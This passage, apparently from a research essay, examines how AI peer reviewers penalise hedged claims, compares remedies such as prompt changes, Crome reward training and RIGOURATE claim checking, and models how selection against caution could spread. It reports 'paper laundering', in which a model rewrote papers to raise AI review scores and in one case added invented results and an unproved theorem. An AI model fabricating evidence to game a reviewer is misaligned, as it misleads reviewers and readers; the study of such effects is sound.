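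AI reviewers can agree closely with human ones on the original papers. Macharla Vasu and colleagues put all scores on a scale from 0 to 1 and measured agreement as 1 minus the gap between a reviewer's score and the average score from the paper's other human reviewers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.882, compared with 0.835 for human reviewers. But a model can match people's scores on ordinary papers and still respond differently than they do to added hedges.

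Nobody appears to have given human reviewers the matched papers. Macharla Vasu and colleagues had human scores only for the originals, and Li and colleagues used human ratings to choose and group their papers, not to compare rewrites. EMBER gave people and models the same texts, but those were short answers to factual questions. It is therefore unknown whether human reviewers would score the hedged papers lower, and by how much.

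### The review prompt

Some of the penalty could come from the instructions. Macharla Vasu and colleagues told their reviewers not to give vague sections the benefit of the doubt, and to lower the scores if an important section was weak or unclear. A model could interpret these lines as an instruction to penalise hedging. "The filter may reduce errors" is less convincing than "the filter reduces errors", at least in the everyday sense, so a reviewer that follows the instructions conscientiously might mark it down.

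The evidence is mostly against this explanation. Removing those instructions for Claude Sonnet 4.6 barely changed its preference for confident papers. Li and colleagues found that a stricter prompt lowered scores overall but did not consistently make reviewers more sensitive to wording. The reward models that Fein and colleagues tested received only a question and an answer, with no reviewing instructions, and still penalised hedging.

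The prompt could still matter for other reviewers, because only one model was tested without the instructions. Every version of the prompt also asked for a review for a leading conference, and a model may associate that task with harsh criticism, whatever else the prompt contains.

### Experiments that would separate the causes

The preference-data explanation is the easiest to test directly. Some developers release versions of the same model saved after it has learned to predict text, after it has learned from example answers, and after preference training. Researchers could give all three versions the same matched papers. The earliest version might not write a usable review, but researchers could still calculate its average rating from the probability it assigns to each score from 1 to 10. If only the last version scored hedged papers lower, that would point to preference training. If the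 earliest version already did so, the tendency must have come at least partly from ordinary text.

Other things change between training stages, so a stronger test would alter only the preference data. Researchers could train two reward models, one on raters' usual choices and one on the same data plus pairs in which hedged and plain answers win equally often. They could then use each one to train a copy of the same chat model and compare the two copies as reviewers. If raters' choices cause the penalty for hedging, the second copy should show less of it.

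Testing imitation requires human reviewers. Each would read one version of a paper, without knowing that another existed, and someone else would read the other version. The formula given earlier for the number of papers also works here. Suppose that one human review has a standard deviation of 1.5 points around its paper's average, which is an invented figure. Detecting a gap of 0.4 points, about the average difference between Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores for confident and hedged versions, would take:

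n = 7.85 × 2 × 1.5² / 0.4² ≈ 220 papers

That means 440 full reviews. Detecting a gap of 0.2 points would take about 880 papers and almost 1,800 reviews, which may be why researchers have so far used models. Abstracts would take much less work to review, but they leave out most of the evidence that should make the wording irrelevant.

The human scores would also help check the rewrites, since some hedged versions contain oddly worded reports of what the authors did. If people marked these versions down as much as the models did, and complained about the same sentences, the rewriting would be a likely cause. If people gave both versions the same scores while the models did not, neither odd wording nor imitation of human reviewers would convincingly explain the models' lower scores.

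## Reducing the penalty without excusing overclaiming

To treat cautious authors fairly, an AI reviewer should give the same score whether a claim is worded cautiously or firmly, as long as the evidence supports both wordings. It should still lower the score when a claim goes beyond its evidence, which can happen through firmer wording alone.

The simplest fix would be a reviewer that ignores hedges and boosters. The invented scores below show how it would treat the team that tested a filter on its training data, if the team had 20 consistent comparisons or only one.

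| Reviewer | 20 comparisons, "reduces errors" | 20 comparisons, "appears to reduce errors" | One comparison, "reduces errors" | One comparison, "appears to reduce errors" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalises hedging | 7.0 | 6.5 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Ignores hedging | 7.0 | 7.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Meets both requirements | 7.0 | 7.0 | 3.5 | 4.0 |

A reviewer that ignores hedging lets overclaiming pass in weak papers, and it can also be unfair to cautious authors. If the team wrote that the filter "may" help with medical scans, which the team never tested, a reviewer that ignored the "may" would mistake speculation for a finding and could mark the team down for it.

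### Changing the instructions

Changing the prompt takes almost no effort, so it is the natural first thing to try. Li and colleagues ran their reviews under both a standard prompt and a strict one. In the strict prompt, they told reviewers not to reward "polished writing, confident framing, or strong claims" without technical support. Reviewers were to start from a rating of 3 (reject), raise it only for concrete evidence, and let better rhetoric affect mainly the presentation score. Overclaimed results were also listed among the reasons for a 3, so the prompt addressed both requirements.

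Reviewers became harsher but no less sensitive to wording. The average rating of the rewritten papers fell by 1.36 points, from 6.30 to 4.93, and 95% of papers scored lower. The ranking of the papers changed little, with a correlation of 0.86 between the two prompts. The gaps between opposite rewrites, averaged over all reviewers and both rewriting models, did not shrink:

| Versions compared | Gap under standard prompt | Gap under strict prompt |
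|---|---|---|
| More assertive and more cautious about claims and novelty | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| More and less emphasis on favourable comparisons | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| Broader and narrower scope | 0.42 | 0.43 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the strict prompt did not consistently strengthen or weaken the effects, which varied between reviewers. The rating scale may explain some of the growth in the averages. Reviewers could give only 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 or 10, so a one-step drop takes one point from a paper rated 6 but two from a paper rated 5.

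The instruction may also have targeted the wrong bias. It warned against rewarding confidence, but the experiments with added hedges and boosters suggest that models mostly penalise caution, so a reviewer could follow the instruction and still mark a hedged paper down. The strict prompt also ruled out credit for "vague" evidence, and a model might count hedging as vagueness.

Macharla Vasu and colleagues tried shortening the prompt instead. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the confident and hedged versions of 126 papers with their full prompt and with two neutral variants. One variant left out the reviewer's responsibilities, the criteria and the descriptions of each rating. The other also dropped a sentence asking for fair and substantive feedback. For contrast, they also tested the prompt that tells the reviewer to weigh linguistic style.

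| Prompt | Confident version scored higher | Hedged version scored higher | Ratio | Only confident version accepted | Only hedged version accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 36% | 4% | 9.0 | 18.3% | 3.2% |
| Shorter | 35% | 4% | 8.8 | 17.5% | 3.2% |
| Shortest | 41% | 6% | 7.4 | 26.2% | 2.4% |
| Told to weigh style | 27% | 7% | 4.0 | 14.5% | 0.9% |

The fall in the ratio from 9.0 to 7.4 is not a sign of progress. Under each prompt, fewer than ten papers scored higher in the hedged version, so one or two papers can change the ratio substantially. The average gap was 0.4 points under all three neutral prompts, and the shortest of them produced the most decision flips in favour of confident wording.

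None of these four prompts mentions hedging. A more direct instruction would tell the reviewer to judge the reported evidence, to lower scores when a claim is stronger than its evidence, and not to lower them because a claim is hedged. Some models responded when Macharla Vasu and colleagues told them to give style more weight. The strict prompt's results suggest that it is harder to make a model give style less weight, so an organiser should test such an instruction before relying on it.

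### Standardising or averaging the wording

Organisers could instead remove the differences in wording before the AI reviewer sees them. A language model would rewrite every submission in the same neutral register, and the reviewer would score only the rewritten version. If the hedged and firm versions of a paper were identical after rewriting, they would receive the same score, apart from noise.

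The 2026 experiments are only indirect evidence here, because their rewrites were meant to create differences rather than remove them. They do show that rewriting alone can shift scores. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the confident rewrites 0.10 points below the originals, while GPT-5.5 scored them 0.07 points above. The effect also depends on which model does the rewriting. When Li and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 strengthen six aspects of a paper's presentation at once, average scores rose by 0.29 points under the standard prompt, compared with 0.02 when GPT-5.5 did the rewriting. A conference that reworded submissions would therefore need to set its acceptance threshold using reworded papers.

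Rewording every paper might at least reduce the advantage of authors who already use a model to improve their scores. Baumann and colleagues call this practice "paper laundering" and found that it could significantly raise AI reviewers' scores. But rewording every paper may not remove the whole advantage, since a second round of rewriting by Claude Opus 4.8 still raised scores.

Rewriting the 22,977 papers that reached full review at AAAI would cost about $115,000 at the five dollars per paper that Li and colleagues paid. AAAI's reviews cost less than a dollar per paper. Authors might also object to a review of text they didn't write, especially if the rewrite changed a claim.

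Averaging works differently. Reviewers would score several wordings of each paper, and the paper would receive the mean. This removes the bias only if every paper goes through the same range of wordings. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two teams report identical research worth a 6, that one of them hedges, and that the reviewer takes off 0.4 points for hedging:

| Versions averaged | Team that hedges | Team that doesn't |
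|---|---|---|
| The original only | 5.6 | 6.0 |
| Three paraphrases that keep the authors' level of hedging | 5.6 | 6.0 |
| One hedged and one firm rewrite | 5.8 | 5.8 |

Ordinary paraphrases do not change the gap because they all carry the same penalty. Reviewing both a hedged and a firm rewrite of each paper gives both teams half the penalty and also reduces noise. At Li and colleagues' prices, however, two rewrites and two reviews would cost $10.40 per paper, compared with 20 cents for one review. Neither 2026 experiment tested this remedy.

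Both methods have the same flaw as the reviewer that ignores hedging. A neutral rewrite can soften an overclaim by changing "clearly reduces" to "reduces", or create one by changing "may reduce" to "reduces". Averaging credits a team that overclaims for a cautious version it never wrote. An organiser who used either method would still need to check the original claims separately.

### Training a judge on matched pairs

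Developers can also train a judge to ignore some differences and respond to others. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, did this for reward models with a method called Crome. It adds two kinds of artificial pairs to the usual examples of people's choices between answers:

1. A language model lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as factual accuracy.
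2. It rewrites an answer to make one of these qualities better or worse. The better version is labelled the winner.
3. Two answers are attached to an unrelated question and labelled a tie, since neither answers it.
4. The researchers keep the artificial pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about, and train a new one on these and the original data.

The tied answers may differ in length, format and tone, so the model learns that such differences alone should not affect the score. If d is the difference between the two scores and σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^−d) is the formula given earlier for raters' choices, training tries to minimise these quantities:

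- for a pair with a winner, where d is the winner's score minus the loser's: −ln σ(d)
- for a tied pair: −½ [ln σ(d) + ln σ(−d)]

As d increases from 0 to 2, the quantity falls from 0.69 to 0.13 for a pair with a winner, so separating the scores helps the model. For a tied pair, it rises from 0.69 to 1.13, so keeping the scores together helps.

The same structure could meet both requirements in peer review. Hedged and firm versions of a well-supported claim would tie, while a calibrated claim would beat an overclaim based on the same evidence.

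With a small Google model as the base, reward models trained with Crome were 87.8% accurate on RewardBench, a standard test, compared with 81.2% after ordinary training and 82.5% with an earlier method called RRM. Srivastava and colleagues then used reWordBench, which tests the same skills after changes that should not affect the verdict, such as paraphrases or stray punctuation. Crome beat RRM on 21 of the 23 kinds of change.

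Crome's accuracy was still 19.8% lower on reWordBench than on RewardBench, and RRM's was 21.5% lower. Most of Crome's lead on reworded text therefore came from being a better judge overall, and only a little from being less sensitive to wording. These tests covered chat, safety and reasoning answers, not research papers.

Peer review has no obvious equivalent of an unrelated question, so a judge of papers would probably need ties made from matched rewrites. Srivastava and colleagues tried something similar by rewriting the worse answer to match the better one's content while keeping its own style. This gave the best results of any variant on reWordBench. But they warn that a rewrite can change content by accident. For instance, labelling "should preserve" and "preserves" as a tie would teach a judge to overlook the kind of overclaim it ought to catch.

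This remedy also requires access to the judge's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Organisers could retrain an open model such as Gemma3, but usually not a commercial model they reach over the internet.

### Checking each claim against the evidence

Unlike the other remedies, claim checking starts from the overclaiming requirement. James and colleagues built RIGOURATE to measure how far each claim in a paper goes beyond the paper's own evidence. It works in three steps:

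1. Extract the authors' own claims from the abstract and introduction.
2. Search the rest of the paper for text, tables and figures that support each claim.
3. Give the claim an overstatement score from 0 (well stated) to 1 (clearly overstated), with a short justification.

To build the training data, eight language models identified 10,641 claims in 872 ICLR and NeurIPS papers, about 12 per paper, and scored each claim both with and without the paper's peer reviews. Including the reviews raised the score by 0.028 on average.

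James and colleagues then trained smaller models to do the job alone. Training raised the score of a model with 8 billion parameters from 0.32 to 0.58, where 1 means perfect agreement with the eight models' average scores. The best of the untrained models, which included GPT-5-mini, reached 0.49. These figures measure how well a model can imitate the eight models. There is less evidence that the eight models are right, because the human check covered only 30 claims.

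Finding the evidence is also hard. The best trained search model usually ranked a relevant passage at or near the top, but its first 20 results contained only 48% of the supporting passages, partly because a typical claim had more than 20 of them. If the search misses a table, a well-supported claim could look overstated.

In a case study, James and colleagues kept the evidence fixed and changed only the claim. They used a paper about embeddings that one of them had co-written.

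| Claim, shortened | Overstatement score |
|---|---|
| "We formally prove" that embeddings converge at the origin | 0.85 |
| Embeddings show "a consistent inward movement", which "clarifies" some regions | 0.6 |
| "We find" that embeddings move towards the origin | 0.2 |
| Observations "suggest" that this movement is one of several dynamics | 0.1 |

The order is right because the paper contained experiments but no proof. A preference for confident wording would produce the opposite order, but a system that merely counted confident words might also produce the right one. The reverse test would keep "we formally prove" and add a valid proof to the evidence. If the score stayed at 0.85, the system would be reacting to the words rather than the evidence.

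Claim checking could add the penalty for overstatement that neutral rewording lacks. An organiser could have the AI reviewer score the reworded paper, then subtract the original claim's overstatement score. In the example at the start of this section, suppose the reworded paper scored 7 with 20 comparisons and 4 with one. If "reduces errors" had an overstatement score of 0.5 when it rested on one comparison, and the other three claims scored 0, the final scores would be 7, 7, 3.5 and 4, which meets both requirements.

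James and colleagues say that a high score should prompt closer human review and should not be a basis for rejection. A conference could send the flagged claims to a human reviewer or ask the authors to reword them, as TMLR already allows. The scoring should need only modest computing power, since James and colleagues trained their models on a single graphics processor.

### Whether AI reviewers notice overclaiming

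If AI reviewers already lowered their scores for unsupported claims, organisers would only need to remove the hedging penalty. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, Dycke and Gurevych (2026) tested whether they do by damaging the logic of nearly 150 papers on AI and language processing.

They treat a paper as a hierarchy in which methods produce results, results support conclusions, and conclusions support the main findings. A language model extracted this structure from each paper, broke one of the links and edited the text to match. There were three kinds of damage:

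| What changed | Original | Damaged version |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | A speech model outperforms text-only baselines and earlier speech models | It outperforms "all existing models" |
| Conclusion | A method raises accuracy by 5% | It raises accuracy by 5%, with "an even greater improvement of 7%" also observed |
| Result | ChatGPT's consistency score is 0.907 | The score is 0.807, but the conclusion drawn from it remains |

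Other edits to findings turned a correlation into a cause, reversed cause and effect, or removed the conditions under which a claim held. For comparison, Dycke and Gurevych made harmless edits, such as switching between American and British spelling, swapping active and passive sentences, and moving tables to the end.

Several automatic reviewers assessed the original and edited papers. The damage to the papers' logic had no significant effect on the reviews' overall scores, share of positive statements or number of comments about soundness.

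A null result doesn't rule out small effects. If these reviewers were about as noisy as the 2026 ones, the earlier formula implies that a study of 150 papers could reliably detect only drops of at least about 0.16 points with a reviewer like GPT-5.5, or 0.4 with one like Gemini 3.5 Flash. The study also first appeared in August 2025, so it provides little evidence about GPT-5.5 and other later models, which may be better at spotting faulty logic.

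Still, it is a reason not to assume that AI reviewers meet the overclaiming requirement. If a reviewer doesn't notice unsupported claims, removing its hedging penalty would produce the reviewer in the second row of the opening table.

### An acceptance test for organisers

A conference could test both requirements before it lets an AI reviewer near its submissions:

1. Choose about 500 papers from earlier years and fix the pass marks in advance.
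2. Make a firm and a cautious version of each paper, changing only inferences that the evidence supports firmly enough for either wording.
3. Make a third version by taking the firm one and pushing a central claim beyond its evidence.
4. Ask people who know the field to check a sample of all three versions.
5. Review each version three times, separately, using the exact model and prompt that the conference plans to use.

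Some of the overclaims in step 3 should be weakly supported claims that are only missing a hedge. If all of them were like "outperforms all existing models", a reviewer that ignored hedging might still object to them and pass step 3.

Reasonable pass marks on a 10-point scale would be:

- **Wording:** the 95% interval for the average difference between the firm and cautious versions lies entirely between −0.1 and 0.1.
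- **Overclaiming:** the overclaiming version scores lower than the firm one on average, and the 95% interval for the drop lies entirely above 0.1.

The exact limits are a matter of judgement, but a reviewer should not pass the wording test just because the difference is not statistically significant. A small, noisy test would miss a real bias. With 500 papers and three reviews of each version, the interval would extend about 0.09 points either side of the average even for Gemini 3.5 Flash, the noisiest reviewer in the 2026 experiment.

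The organiser should publish:

- the model version, the full prompt and the number of papers
- how much scores vary when the reviewer reads the same version again
- the average differences and their intervals, for the overall rating and for the soundness and evidence scores
- the decision flips in each direction at the conference's own threshold
- how often reviews of the overclaiming version criticise the altered claim, and how often reviews of the firm version criticise the original one

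AAAI did not ask its AI reviewer for ratings. A conference that takes the same approach could instead compare the share of positive statements and the number of soundness comments. Dycke and Gurevych likewise recommend controlled tests, repeated measurements, and collaboration between people and AI.

All six reviewers that Macharla Vasu and colleagues tested would have failed the wording part of this test. The gap between the confident and hedged versions was smallest for GPT-5.5, at 0.14 points, and largest for GLM4.7, at 0.78. The study's hedged versions were more heavily hedged than this test requires, so the gaps here might be smaller.

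At Li and colleagues' prices, the 1,500 rewrites would cost about $7,500 and the 4,500 reviews about $900. People would also need time to check the papers. Li and colleagues spent $29,166 on model calls for their own experiment.

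## Whether AI review would select against intellectual humility

A penalty of 0.4 points for cautious wording, about the average for Claude Sonnet 4.6, may cost a team one acceptance. It could cost science more if other authors notice which papers succeed and stop writing cautiously themselves. The argument that AI review would drive humility out of research writing has four premises:

1. AI reviewers score hedged papers lower than confident papers that report the same research.
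2. Those scores affect which papers conferences and journals publish.
3. Authors learn what succeeds, or copy the style of papers that did.
4. Nothing else rewards caution strongly enough to make up for the loss.

If all four hold, hedged papers become rarer with each round of submissions, even though no author, reviewer or organiser wants that outcome.

The evidence for the first premise is good, at least for machine learning papers. The penalty for hedging also affects accepted papers. When Macharla Vasu and colleagues analysed the 252 accepted and 252 rejected papers separately, every reviewer except Gemini 3.5 Flash scored the confident versions significantly higher in both groups. Gemini 3.5 Flash showed no clear preference among the rejected papers. The result for accepted papers matters because a penalty only on papers that would be rejected anyway would hardly change what gets published.

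### A toy model of selection

The toy model below shows how fast selection could work under simple assumptions and does not predict what will happen. In the first round, authors write half the papers in a confident style and half in a hedged style. An AI reviewer alone decides which papers pass. In the next round, authors use the two styles in the same proportions as the papers that passed.

The reviewer's behaviour comes from the matched papers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted only the confident version of 21.0% of papers and only the hedged version of 2.8%. Suppose that another 30%, an invented figure, pass in either wording. The pass rates are then:

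- confident papers: 30% + 21.0% = 51.0%
- hedged papers: 30% + 2.8% = 32.8%

Out of 100 submissions in the first round, 25.5 confident papers and 16.4 hedged ones pass. Confident papers therefore make up 61% of the accepted papers and of the next round's submissions. Each round multiplies the ratio of confident to hedged papers by 51.0 / 32.8, or about 1.55. After five rounds the ratio is about 9 to 1, so 90% of submissions are confident.

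GPT-5.5 was less sensitive to wording. It accepted only the confident version of 5.6% of papers and only the hedged version of 1.0%. It also scored papers more harshly, so this calculation assumes that 20% of papers pass in both versions. Confident papers would then pass 25.6% of the time and hedged ones 21.0%, and the confident share would reach 73% after five rounds.

These effects shrink quickly if the AI reviewer has less power, for example if it decides only a tenth of the papers while people decide the rest without regard to wording and accept the same share overall.

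| Share of submissions that are confident | Claude decides all | GPT-5.5 decides all | Claude decides a tenth | GPT-5.5 decides a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| After 1 round | 61% | 55% | 51% | 50% |
| After 3 rounds | 79% | 64% | 53% | 51% |
| After 5 rounds | 90% | 73% | 55% | 52% |

If Claude decided a tenth of the papers, the confident share would take about 51 rounds to reach 90%, or about half a century at an annual conference.

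The result also depends on the invented pass rates. If only 10% of papers passed Claude's review regardless of wording, the confident share would reach 99% after five rounds. If 60% did, it would reach 78%. Selection is stronger at a venue that rejects most papers because a larger share of its acceptances depends on wording.

The result depends just as much on how many authors copy the mix of styles in accepted papers. If only a fifth did so each round and the others kept their current style, Claude's figures would give 61% after five rounds instead of 90%.

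The even split at the start is also unrealistic for machine learning, because the original papers contained so few hedges that they were much closer to the confident versions than to the hedged ones. All six reviewers scored the hedged versions significantly below the originals, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma3 scored the confident versions significantly above them. Deleting the few hedges in a typical machine learning paper would therefore gain its author little, while adding many would lower its scores. If 5% of papers started out heavily hedged, then by Claude's figures, that share would fall to 0.6% in five rounds. AI review would mostly keep caution from spreading in this field, whereas a field that hedges more would have more caution to lose.

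### How much AI scores decide

Large conferences rarely base decisions on an AI review alone, although Baumann and colleagues note that some venues are experimenting with fully automated reviewers. More often, a model's rating is one of several. ICLR papers typically get three or four reviews, so if Claude wrote one of four, its 0.4-point gap would change the paper's average by 0.1 points.

Baumann and colleagues compared how well the ratings in human and AI-generated reviews predicted ICLR's 2026 decisions on 8,015 papers that had at least one review of each kind. The human ratings predicted the decisions better. When an accepted paper was paired with a rejected one, the accepted paper had the higher average human rating about 82% of the time and the higher average AI rating about 71% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The 71% does not show that AI ratings influenced the decisions,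 since good papers tend to get high ratings from both human and AI reviewers.

People who work with a model also change what it contributes. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, analysed more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. They used word frequencies to estimate how much of each text a language model had written, and counted a text as AI-assisted if the estimate exceeded 15%. In the latest ICLR meeting they studied, about 27% of reviews and 3% of papers exceeded this threshold.

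Sharma and colleagues found that AI-assisted reviews were more lenient toward weak papers of every kind, and that AI-assisted papers were more often weak. AI-assisted reviewers rated papers without AI assistance 0.25 points higher than other reviewers did, and papers with it 0.63 points higher. The difference between these two gaps remained after adjusting for subject area but disappeared after adjusting for paper quality, so it does not appear to reflect a preference for AI-assisted papers.

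That result removes one possible source of selection, since authors apparently would not gain favour just by using the same tools as their reviewers. However, the study did not measure hedging, and a reviewer could treat AI-assisted papers like any others and still mark down cautious ones.

Sharma and colleagues also had language models write complete reviews. These gave weak and strong papers similar ratings, whereas people who used a model as an aid told them apart better. The senior reviewers who recommend decisions also seem to keep some independence. Given the same reviewer scores, those who used AI assistance recommended acceptance more often than those who didn't, while reports written entirely by a model tended to be harsher. If these people had simply passed on a model's verdict, their recommendations should have been harsher too.

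A conference that has its AI reviewer write comments but give no rating, as AAAI did, removes the most direct way for wording to affect decisions. The comments can still reflect some of the bias. Macharla Vasu and colleagues had another model count the positive and negative remarks in each review. On presentation, the number of positive remarks minus negative ones was 0.29 higher per review for the confident versions. Reviews of those versions were also more positive about methodology, theory and contribution. A committee member who read only the comments would get a slightly better impression of the confident paper, though nobody has measured whether that changes decisions.

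### What authors would learn

Authors would have trouble discovering the penalty for hedging from their own results. They submit one version of a paper and never see how the other version would have scored. Two Claude reviews of the same paper also typically differ by more than the 0.4-point penalty. A team whose hedged paper was rejected could attribute the rejection to its experiments, topic or luck.

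But authors can copy successful papers without knowing why they succeeded, and they can ask a model to review a draft before they submit it. Baumann and colleagues tested what happens when a model also does the revision. They took 60 papers from ICLR 2026, obtained an AI review of each, and asked a language model to rewrite the paper for a higher score. They ran no new experiments, and a rewrite cost about 25 cents. The average rating rose by 0.45 points on the 10-point scale across four sets of instructions, two rewriting models and three reviewer models.

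Baumann and colleagues read the changes in five papers whose scores had risen by at least a point. Most of the changes were stylistic, including more confident abstracts, but one paper had gained a section of invented results, and another a theorem that the original had neither stated nor proved. If the reviewer treated these additions as genuine, they could have raised the papers' scores regardless of style, so the 0.45-point gain overstates the effect of wording alone.

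When the model rewrote the papers, it added an average of 52 hedging words to each and removed 29. It also added 34 words of emphasis, such as "strong" and "robust", and removed 23. An author who imitated these rewrites would learn to hedge more and emphasise more. This is the most direct evidence against the idea that optimising a paper for an AI reviewer will remove its hedges.

The rewriting model may have added hedges because it was instructed to answer every criticism and to keep claims well supported and properly scoped. The obvious way to satisfy a critic who objects to a claim is to qualify it. Reviewers were also instructed to reward authors for being upfront about limitations. The higher scores therefore don't show that the added hedges helped. The hedges may have lowered scores slightly while other changes raised them more.

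The rewritten papers also became more alike. Baumann and colleagues compared embeddings of the abstracts and introductions and found that average similarity rose from 0.497 to 0.529, or 6.5%. They warn of an "intellectual monoculture" in which authors converge on whatever style the AI reviewer scores highly. The increase is better evidence of convergence in general than of a loss of hedging, because embeddings respond only weakly to how certain a claim sounds. Papers rewritten by the same one or two models would probably become more alike whatever style the reviewer scored highly.

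Li and colleagues asked models to make six changes in one rewrite, including more assertive claims, broader scope, more emphasis on favourable comparisons and more sophisticated prose. The gains again depended on which model did the rewriting. Under the strict review prompt, Claude Opus 4.8's rewrites raised average ratings by 0.46 points and GPT-5.5's by only 0.05, and one reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5, scored GPT-5.5's rewrites below the originals.

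A second rewrite by Claude Opus 4.8 raised the gain from 0.29 to 0.41 points under the standard prompt, and a third added little. With GPT-5.5, three rewrites gained only 0.08 points. Showing the rewriting model a review of its first attempt worked no better than telling it to rewrite again without one. An author who doesn't know which model will review a paper can't rely on these gains.

Cautious phrasing lowered scores more predictably. Averaged over all reviewers, rewriting models and prompts, the versions that stated their claims and novelty more cautiously scored 0.35 points below the originals, while the more assertive ones scored 0.19 above. The assertive versions were also 12 percentage points more likely to get a rating of 6 or higher. That gap falls between the toy model's gaps of 18.2 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 4.6 points for GPT-5.5. It includes the effect of claiming more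 or less novelty, so the effect of hedging alone may be smaller.

Li and colleagues also cite research showing that people can deliberately manipulate AI reviewers by altering a manuscript. AI review could select against hedging without any such intent if authors imitated the writing that gets accepted.

### When polishing makes claims firmer

Authors may also lose hedges without trying to please anyone, if a language model rewrites their text. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, studied whether language models preserve a claim's certainty when they rewrite it. In one example, a radiology report listed a chronic lung disease as a possible explanation for extra space behind a patient's breastbone, and a model's paraphrase presented the disease as the cause.

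The main experiment on science used 397 single-sentence findings from research papers. Five models rewrote each one, first as a plain paraphrase and then as if for a newspaper. Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, judged whether each rewrite or its source sounded more certain, without knowing which was which. It compared each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, so that a preference for one position would not affect the result. To check the judge, Belem and colleagues collected ratings from 129 people. The people often disagreed with one another, but the judge's rankings had a correlation of 0.47 with the average opinion, compared with 0.34 for a typical person's.

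When asked only to paraphrase, the models changed the certainty of 38% to 64% of the findings. Across both tasks, three of the five models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. The other two, GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.3 70B, raised and lowered it roughly equally often.

The tests on whole abstracts were closer to what authors do with a paper, and their results were more lopsided. When the five models paraphrased, simplified or summarised 500 abstracts, each made 11% to 23% of the claims firmer, 3 to 11 times as many as it made weaker. Belem and colleagues call this initial evidence because they have not checked the method for longer texts against human judgement in the same way.

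When scientific findings were paraphrased repeatedly, most of the added certainty came with the first rewrite. In the radiology reports, certainty kept increasing. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of sentences firmer after one pass and 40% after five. The radiology sentences contained about three times as many expressions of uncertainty, so there was more hedging to remove. If that explains the difference, heavily hedged papers might also lose a little more of their hedging with every round of polishing.

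When Belem and colleagues told the models to preserve the meaning, add nothing and keep the original level of certainty, the share of paraphrases that changed the level of certainty fell from 51% to 40%, and increases became about as common as decreases. An author who uses such an instruction would no longer sound more certain on average, but would still need to check each claim.

These findings seem to conflict with the extra hedges in the papers rewritten for higher scores. But one experiment supplied a critical review, while the other asked only for a rewrite, and the two measured different things. A paper can gain hedging words overall while its main claims become firmer. The more confident abstracts that Baumann and colleagues noticed suggest that this sometimes happened.

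Horn (2001), in *The Consequences of Citing Hedged Statements in Scientific Research Articles*, reported that scientists, too, often change hedges when they paraphrase earlier findings, which can change how uncertain those findings appear. Language models could make such changes much more common, because authors now use them on whole manuscripts. According to Times Higher Education's *AI’s hyperbole ‘making journal abstracts harder to read’*, a study of more than 820,000 preprint abstracts found that words such as "pivotal", "notable" and "exceptional" became markedly more common in computer science after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

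If hedging declines over the next few years, AI reviewers will be only one possible cause, because authors' own writing tools could produce much the same decline even if every reviewer were human.

### Hedging was already in decline

Scientists were hedging less long before language models could review papers. In *Promoting research by reducing uncertainty in academic writing*, Yao, Wei and Wang (2023) found that words of doubt and uncertainty became significantly less common in the full text of research articles in the journal *Science* from 1997 to 2021. They suggest that researchers may drop hedges as a subtle way to promote their work, and note that the decline correlates with a rise in positive language.

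That correlation only weakly supports the explanation. Any two quantities that change steadily over the same 25 years will correlate, whether or not they share a cause. Hedging could also have fallen because studies grew larger and their evidence stronger, in which case firmer wording would be justified.

The decline extends beyond one journal. The Brazilian magazine Pesquisa FAPESP describes a study of health and medicine abstracts in which almost one word in 100 was a hedge in the 1950s. The rate has since nearly halved. Sentences shortened over a similar period, from 29 words in 1960 to fewer than 15 in 2021, so part of the decline in hedging may reflect a general move toward plainer prose.

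Claims of novelty have become more common at the same time. *Self-promotion and the need to be first in science* (2021) reports a search of the titles and abstracts of nearly 743,000 articles published from 1975 to 2019 in 176 ecology and environmental biology journals. The researchers read each match for the phrase "the first" and found 42,585 that claimed priority. In the leading journals, the share of articles with such a claim rose by about one percentage point every five years. The near absence of claims before 1990 may be misleading, since the database holds few abstracts from those years.

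The claims were more common in the lower-ranked half of journals, which suggests that competition for the best journals did not drive this trend. Authors aiming for less prestigious journals may feel a greater need to promote their work, or editors at the top journals may delete more of the promotional language.

The same search found more phrases such as "to the best of our knowledge". *Self-promotion and the need to be first in science* treats these as an excuse for not searching the literature thoroughly, but they are arguably also hedges. Authors who write "to the best of our knowledge, this is the first study" make a large claim and protect themselves at once, and a count of hedges alone would record the sentence as cautious.

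Human reviewers and editors did not reverse decades of declining caution, which supports the premise that other checks are weak. The decline also means that AI reviewers would add to an existing pressure. A fall in hedging after conferences adopt AI review would be evidence of the AI reviewers' influence only if it were faster than the earlier trend, or faster than at similar venues without AI review.

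### What would have to push back

In the toy model with Claude's figures, the share of confident papers stops growing only if a later check rejects 36% of the confident papers that passed the AI review and none of the hedged ones. With GPT-5.5's figures, the check would need to reject 18% of the confident papers.

Some venues do lean in that direction, including NeurIPS and TMLR with the guidelines described earlier. *PNAS*, a leading general science journal, tells authors not to claim novelty or priority, according to *Self-promotion and the need to be first in science*. None of these venues has published evidence on how many overconfident papers its policy stops, so it is hard to tell whether the policies come near 18%, let alone 36%.

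Readers can also penalize overclaiming, especially if a later study contradicts the result. But this happens after publication, sometimes years later, and many results are never retested. Every submission gets a review score within months, so a low score is likely to matter more to a doctoral student who needs a paper accepted this year.

### Who would lose most

Selection would fall hardest on authors who hedge more than their competitors, and the evidence about who they are is thin.

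*Self-promotion and the need to be first in science* cites a 2019 study by Lerchenmueller and colleagues, which found that men are more likely than women to describe their research in positive terms. The AI reviewers that Li and colleagues tested rewarded assertive claims of novelty, which could favour men on average. But praising one's own work differs from stating a finding without a hedge. Neither 2026 experiment compared papers by men and women, so a gender gap in AI review scores remains a reasonable guess.

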